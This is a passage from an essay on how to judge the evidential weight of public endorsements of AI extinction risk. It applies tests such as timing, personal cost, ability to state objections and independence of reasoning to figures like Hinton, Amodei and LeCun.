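A famous first signer makes the list even less informative. If the first researcher is known to have even slightly better evidence than the rest, the second will follow her at once, and the whole list then reflects only her evidence. According to the Talmud, the judges of the ancient Jewish high court voted in reverse order of seniority, and some courts still do. An organiser who wanted an informative list would collect the junior researchers' signatures before telling them that Geoffrey Hinton had signed.

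Cascades also break easily. Everyone in one knows that the agreement is based on very little information, so a small piece of public news can send people back to their own judgment, and even a suspicion that circumstances have changed may be enough. Conformity that people enforce by punishing dissenters lasts much longer. Support that vanishes after one disappointing year therefore probably came from a cascade, whether or not the position was true.

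The model leaves out conversation. If the researchers could see one another's evidence, they would eventually settle on the right answer. But in one variation that Bikhchandani and colleagues describe, each person hears the private evidence of only the person just before them, and a wrong cascade can still start and last forever. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* let people only sign or stay silent. Asking for a probability would have revealed more, because someone with weak evidence could answer 5% and someone with strong evidence 40%.

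### Do followers count at all?

Goldman asked his readers to imagine a guru with slavish followers. Whatever the guru believes, they believe, so a thousand of them add nothing to his word. Goldman then showed that a follower doesn't have to be slavish for this to hold. What matters, once the legislator has taken account of the leader, is

extra weight of a follower = chance that he agrees when the leader is right ÷ chance that he agrees when the leader is wrong.

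Suppose that Owen, the pharmacist who signed because researchers he trusts had signed, agrees with Hinton 80% of the time whether Hinton is right or wrong. He doesn't follow Hinton blindly, since he disagrees one time in five, but his ratio is still 1. If he agreed 80% of the time when Hinton is right and only 60% when Hinton is wrong, his signature would multiply the odds that Hinton is right by 1.33. Goldman thought a second believer could have a ratio above 1 in two ways. He can reach the conclusion independently, like another eyewitness to the same accident, or he can listen to the first believer's reasons, look for flaws the first believer missed, and agree only if he finds none.

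The philosopher Jennifer Lackey replied in 2013 that dependent agreement can still count. Hardly anybody whose opinion deserves attention is as passive as the guru's followers. A person can get a belief entirely from someone else and still monitor whether that source is competent and honest, and would drop the belief if the source began to look unreliable. Colleagues on a joint project also depend on one another while each contributes something. Coady objected more formally in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's proof needs an assumption he isn't entitled to.

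The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Goldman's formula already gives weight to a follower who notices mistakes. They differ over how many followers do. Owen would notice if a researcher owned shares in an AI company or kept contradicting himself, but not if the researcher was wrong about how neural networks learn. If Hinton is wrong about AI, he is probably making an honest technical mistake that Owen can't detect, so Owen's endorsement adds very little in this case.

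A legislator can't observe Owen's reasoning, but *Belief dependence* (2019) suggests a more practical test, which is whether she could have predicted the agreement. If twenty people were certain to agree, their shared belief is only as much evidence as one of them believing it alone. Anyone could have predicted that Nate Soares, who runs the institute Yudkowsky founded, would agree with Yudkowsky, but few people in 2020 would have predicted that Hinton would. The test is easy to misuse in hindsight, when every agreement looks predictable.

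### Timing and cost

No single test sorts endorsers well. Suppose that 90% of people like Ruth pass a given test and 30% of people like Bianca do. In the group where only 10% are like Ruth, a signature from someone who has passed is worth a ratio of about 1.35 instead of 1.2. Three such tests would raise the ratio to 2.2, almost as much as a signature from the careful group. That assumes passing one test doesn't make someone like Bianca more likely to pass the next, but a Bianca with a good press office may pass all three.

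The date of an endorsement is the easiest thing to check. Somebody who first mentioned AI risk two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic may well have been joining in. But whether someone was following a fashion depends on what the people around them believed at the time. A student who moved into a house full of rationalists in 2012 and began to worry about AI that winter was joining a majority. A Republican congressional aide who began to worry about it in early 2025 may have been the only one in the office who did.

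It helps more to ask what had changed just before the person spoke. She may have been learning if something about AI had changed, but probably not if the only change was that more people were talking about it. Both changed at once in the spring of 2023, so knowing that someone spoke in those months is almost no help in telling whether she was learning.

A personal sacrifice is evidence that someone sincerely holds a belief, but not that the belief is true. Members of doomsday cults make large sacrifices for false beliefs. If a researcher is so convinced of the danger that he would have resigned from his lab whether or not it was real, his resignation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of the danger, however much he gave up. Sacrifices are also hard for outsiders to measure. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, but he also became one of the most famous people in his field overnight,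 and nobody else can say how he weighed the two.

Interests are easier to look up. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The researchers needn't have lied, because interests also affect what people notice. A lab's employee has a financial reason to think AI is safe, and an employee of a charity that raises money to prevent extinction has a reason to think it is dangerous. An endorsement therefore counts for more when it goes against the endorser's interests.

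### Stating the argument and the best objection to it

A person who endorses the case for AI risk because others do has no reason to learn the objections to it. Supporters often say, for example, that an AI could design a deadly virus. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in biology and computer science, replies that a design doesn't make or spread anything. He compares the task to building Lego without instructions, because the bricks won't assemble themselves when somebody tips them on the floor. Vesti.bg's *Наистина ли изкуственият интелект ще убие всички ни?* also quotes Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who answers that scientists already ask chatbots which experiments to run, so a cleverer system could trick a scientist into doing the laboratory work. A supporter who knows this exchange has at least considered an objection.

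Someone who gives a good argument about AI risk may have memorised it. Alon Torres, an activist, publishes a one-page crib sheet for people meeting members of Congress, with a plan for a 30-minute meeting, memorable phrases, key analogies, and responses to common objections. The *AI Safety Briefing* that goes with it includes the line "A restaurant owner has more legal obligations than an AI developer." There is nothing wrong with preparing for a meeting, but a legislator who repeats the restaurant line shows only that she remembers it.

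Chatbots have weakened the test further, since anyone can now get a fluent summary of the argument in seconds. A Los Angeles Times columnist quoted ChatGPT to explain why nobody understands how a model reaches its conclusions. The explanation was reasonable, but a reader can't tell from it how much the columnist understood.

The length and polish of an argument are poor guides too. On Lex Fridman's podcast, guests who drew pessimistic conclusions about AI supported them with an average of 5.85 premises, while optimists used 5.47. Koçak and colleagues suggest that the pessimists may have felt they had to argue harder. Goldman accepted that a layperson can learn something from a debate in which one expert answers every point and the other can't, but warned that quick, smooth answers may only be the result of good coaching.

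An unrehearsed question tests an endorsement better than a request for a summary. A questioner can change one step of the argument and ask the signer what follows, such as which parts still hold if AI improves slowly over thirty years instead of suddenly. Ruth could answer, because she decided that the case holds up without rapid self-improvement. Someone who had learned the argument as a list would have to guess. Owen would also fail, although he isn't following fashion, so failure shows only that the person didn't work the argument out.

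### Naming what would change one's mind

Someone who has reasoned her way to an endorsement should be able to say what would make her withdraw it. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made a similar demand of the whole position when she told Vesti.bg that scientific claims must be open to refutation, or they begin to resemble religious ones.

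Nobody can test human extinction, but people can still name conditions that would change their minds. Ruth's condition was a reliable way to set an AI's goals. The 2025 superintelligence statement also includes conditions for ending the prohibition it calls for.

People asked what would change their minds can evade the question by naming a condition so vague that nothing will ever meet it, or one that could only be met after everyone was dead. Many forget what they said. Stronger evidence comes from people who have already changed their minds for a reason they can explain, as Karnofsky did after seeing how AI researchers received Bostrom's book.

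### Conduct and private talk

If people believe what they say about AI, it should affect what they do, but they can be quite afraid and still reasonably live ordinary lives. Critics ask why anyone who fears extinction within ten years still pays into a pension. A person who puts the chance at 10% should keep paying, because they have a 90% chance of needing the pension.

Observers can learn more from people's conduct when the two beliefs they are trying to tell apart call for different actions. Someone who thinks AI risk is real and that protest could reduce it will sometimes protest, while someone who only likes the company of people who worry will go to the parties but skip the committee work. Even then, the observer has to know what else the person believes, because someone who thinks the risk is real but that nothing can reduce it will behave like someone who only pretends to worry.

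Private remarks are useful evidence of what people believe because the speaker has less of an audience to please. If an executive sounds calm on television and frightened at dinner, the remarks at dinner are probably closer to what the executive thinks. But most reports of private remarks come from one listener with a point to make. The other guests are also an audience. In parts of San Francisco, admitting dread about AI may be as conventional as admitting stress about work, and a guest who thinks the danger is exaggerated might keep quiet.

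### Independence of route

The last test is whether endorsers reached their views independently of one another, so it applies to groups. The legislator can ask each endorser where they first heard the argument and who convinced them, then count how many separate sources the answers trace back to.

Small disagreements are another clue. Ruth accepts most of the standard case but rejects one step, which suggests she worked through the argument herself. Someone who accepts every part in the standard words may have adopted it without examining it. But people also disagree for show, as Simmel would have expected.

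### Four endorsers and a sceptic

The people who have publicly supported some version of the warning include Hinton, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the singer Sheryl Crow, and a British parliamentarian who signed ControlAI's statement after one briefing. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has dismissed it for more than a decade.

| | Hinton | Amodei | The parliamentarian | Crow | LeCun |
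|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | During the surge of 2023 | Years before it | After a briefing | After Coxon's posts | Before and after opinion turned |
| Cost | Some | Little so far | Little | Little | Some |
| States the argument and an objection | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Not in public | Yes |
| Says what would change his or her mind | In part | In part | No | No | Vaguely |
| Conduct fits words | Yes | Disputed | Too early to say | Unknown | Yes |
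| Private fits public | No known gap | Perhaps more afraid in private | Unknown | Unknown | No known gap |
| Independent route | Largely | In part | No | No | Largely |

The timing of Hinton's endorsement counts most against him, because he spoke in the same weeks as everyone else. But he based his position on how machines learn. Thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn something different and share it almost instantly, whereas people have to explain things to one another in sentences. He concluded that digital minds might turn out to be better than biological ones. This claim is specific enough for other specialists to dispute.

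Hinton's numbers deserve less weight than his reasons. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain Their Case*. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had posted almost the same figure that week. The legislator should treat Hinton's answer as agreement that the figure was reasonable, not as a second estimate. Hinton knows how neural networks learn, but he has no special knowledge of whether governments could contain a dangerous one.

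Amodei easily passes the test of timing. In 2016, five years before he helped to found Anthropic, he co-wrote a widely read paper on accidents in machine learning, though it was about unwanted behaviour in general and hardly mentioned extinction. His conduct is harder to judge, because he has put the chance of a catastrophe for civilisation at 10 to 25% and his company builds the technology that could cause it.

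This needn't be hypocrisy. If he thinks that others will build the technology anyway and that a careful company lowers the danger, he should do roughly what he is doing. But an ambitious man who didn't believe in the danger could do the same and give the same explanation. The way to tell them apart is to look for actions that only someone sincere would take, such as accepting a binding limit that hurts Anthropic more than its rivals. He has asked for laws that would let the government block risky training. If one passes and the government uses it against his company, his response would help show whether he is sincere.

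Amodei's endorsement is probably reasoned, since the evidence about what he and his colleagues say in private suggests it isn't marketing. Coxon described executives who were more frightened in private than in the press, and wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but "are locked in a race to get there first". Zvi Mowshowitz singles out Anthropic among the labs whose staff may lack permission to discuss extinction in public. Amodei's endorsement is still weak evidence of AI risk, because he has a stake in the outcome and long-standing ties to the people who first made the argument.

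The parliamentarian is harder to place, but was probably deferring, as Owen did, to the scientists mentioned at the start of the statement. ControlAI has used the same approach in Washington, where it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025. A colleague learns little about AI from each extra signature, because she could have predicted that about half the people briefed would sign. She learns more from what the signer does later. A signer who asks her own question in a debate, or votes for a restriction that her party's leaders oppose, has begun to treat the claim as something she believes.

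Everything publicly known about Crow fits both deference and fashion. She may have read Coxon and Hubinger, decided that people in their position ought to know, and been horrified, which would be reasonable. Or she may have been repeating what her friends were saying. The difference doesn't matter to the legislator, who has already heard from Coxon and Hubinger. Either way, Crow's alarm adds almost nothing to theirs for the legislator, though it may still influence the public.

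LeCun does well on most of the tests. He held his view when nearly all his colleagues shared it and kept it after Hinton and Bengio had publicly changed sides, which must have been uncomfortable. He also gives reasons, so Koçak and colleagues could lay out his argument step by step. He thinks that every technological breakthrough has provoked countermeasures, and that AI advances spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a decisive lead. He left Meta to start a company that builds AI on a different principle from today's language models. This fits his claim that those models lack something essential, but it also gives him a financial stake in that claim.

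His record of predictions is worse. In January 2022 he told Fridman that a system trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Within about a year, ChatGPT could answer questions of that kind. He has also said that researchers should have at least a hint of a design for a machine smarter than a house cat before anyone hurries to control machines much smarter than people. He could say indefinitely that nobody has met this apparent condition for changing his mind, because AI has since solved a famous problem in mathematics and still can't do everything a cat can.

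LeCun's scepticism and Hinton's fear are both reasoned, but at least one of them is badly wrong, and the tests can't show which. The tests can distinguish LeCun from someone who has only picked up the word "doomer" online, because that person would fail the same tests as Bianca.

### When following is reasonable

Several of these tests are unfair to Owen, who can't state the best objection and didn't reach his view independently. It would be fairer to ask him how he chose whom to follow.

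The dispute among the Turing Award winners Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shows how hard the choice is. They have the same credentials, so Owen can't use those to choose between them. The two-to-one split is little help either, because the three worked together for years. Goldman thought a layperson's best guide might be an expert's past record, because claims that only experts can assess at first may later become easy for anyone to check. For example, people without training can't calculate the date of the next eclipse, but they can see whether it happens on the day predicted. Owen can check who correctly predicted the speed of AI's progress, and that counts against LeCun. But being right about progress doesn't guarantee being right about extinction, which Owen can't check.

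Someone who defers to experts should also be about as confident as they are. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the risk at 5%, and Hinton speaks of 10% within a decade. If Owen says the experts have convinced him that everyone is going to die, he is no longer deferring to them, and neither is a sceptic who says the experts consider the whole idea nonsense. Both got their conclusions elsewhere and are using the experts' authority to support them.

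Owen may be perfectly sensible to defer to others, but his endorsement adds no new evidence. A researcher who trusts her own evidence too much may be less sensible than Owen, yet Bikhchandani and colleagues show that people like her make later decisions more accurate, because others can learn something from what they do.

Owen could fix most of this by saying whom he relied on. If he wrote "I trust Hinton on this" beside his name, the legislator would know not to count Hinton twice, and stating the reason publicly wouldn't weaken it. Bianca's signature would lose its effect if she wrote "I signed because my guests had" beside it.
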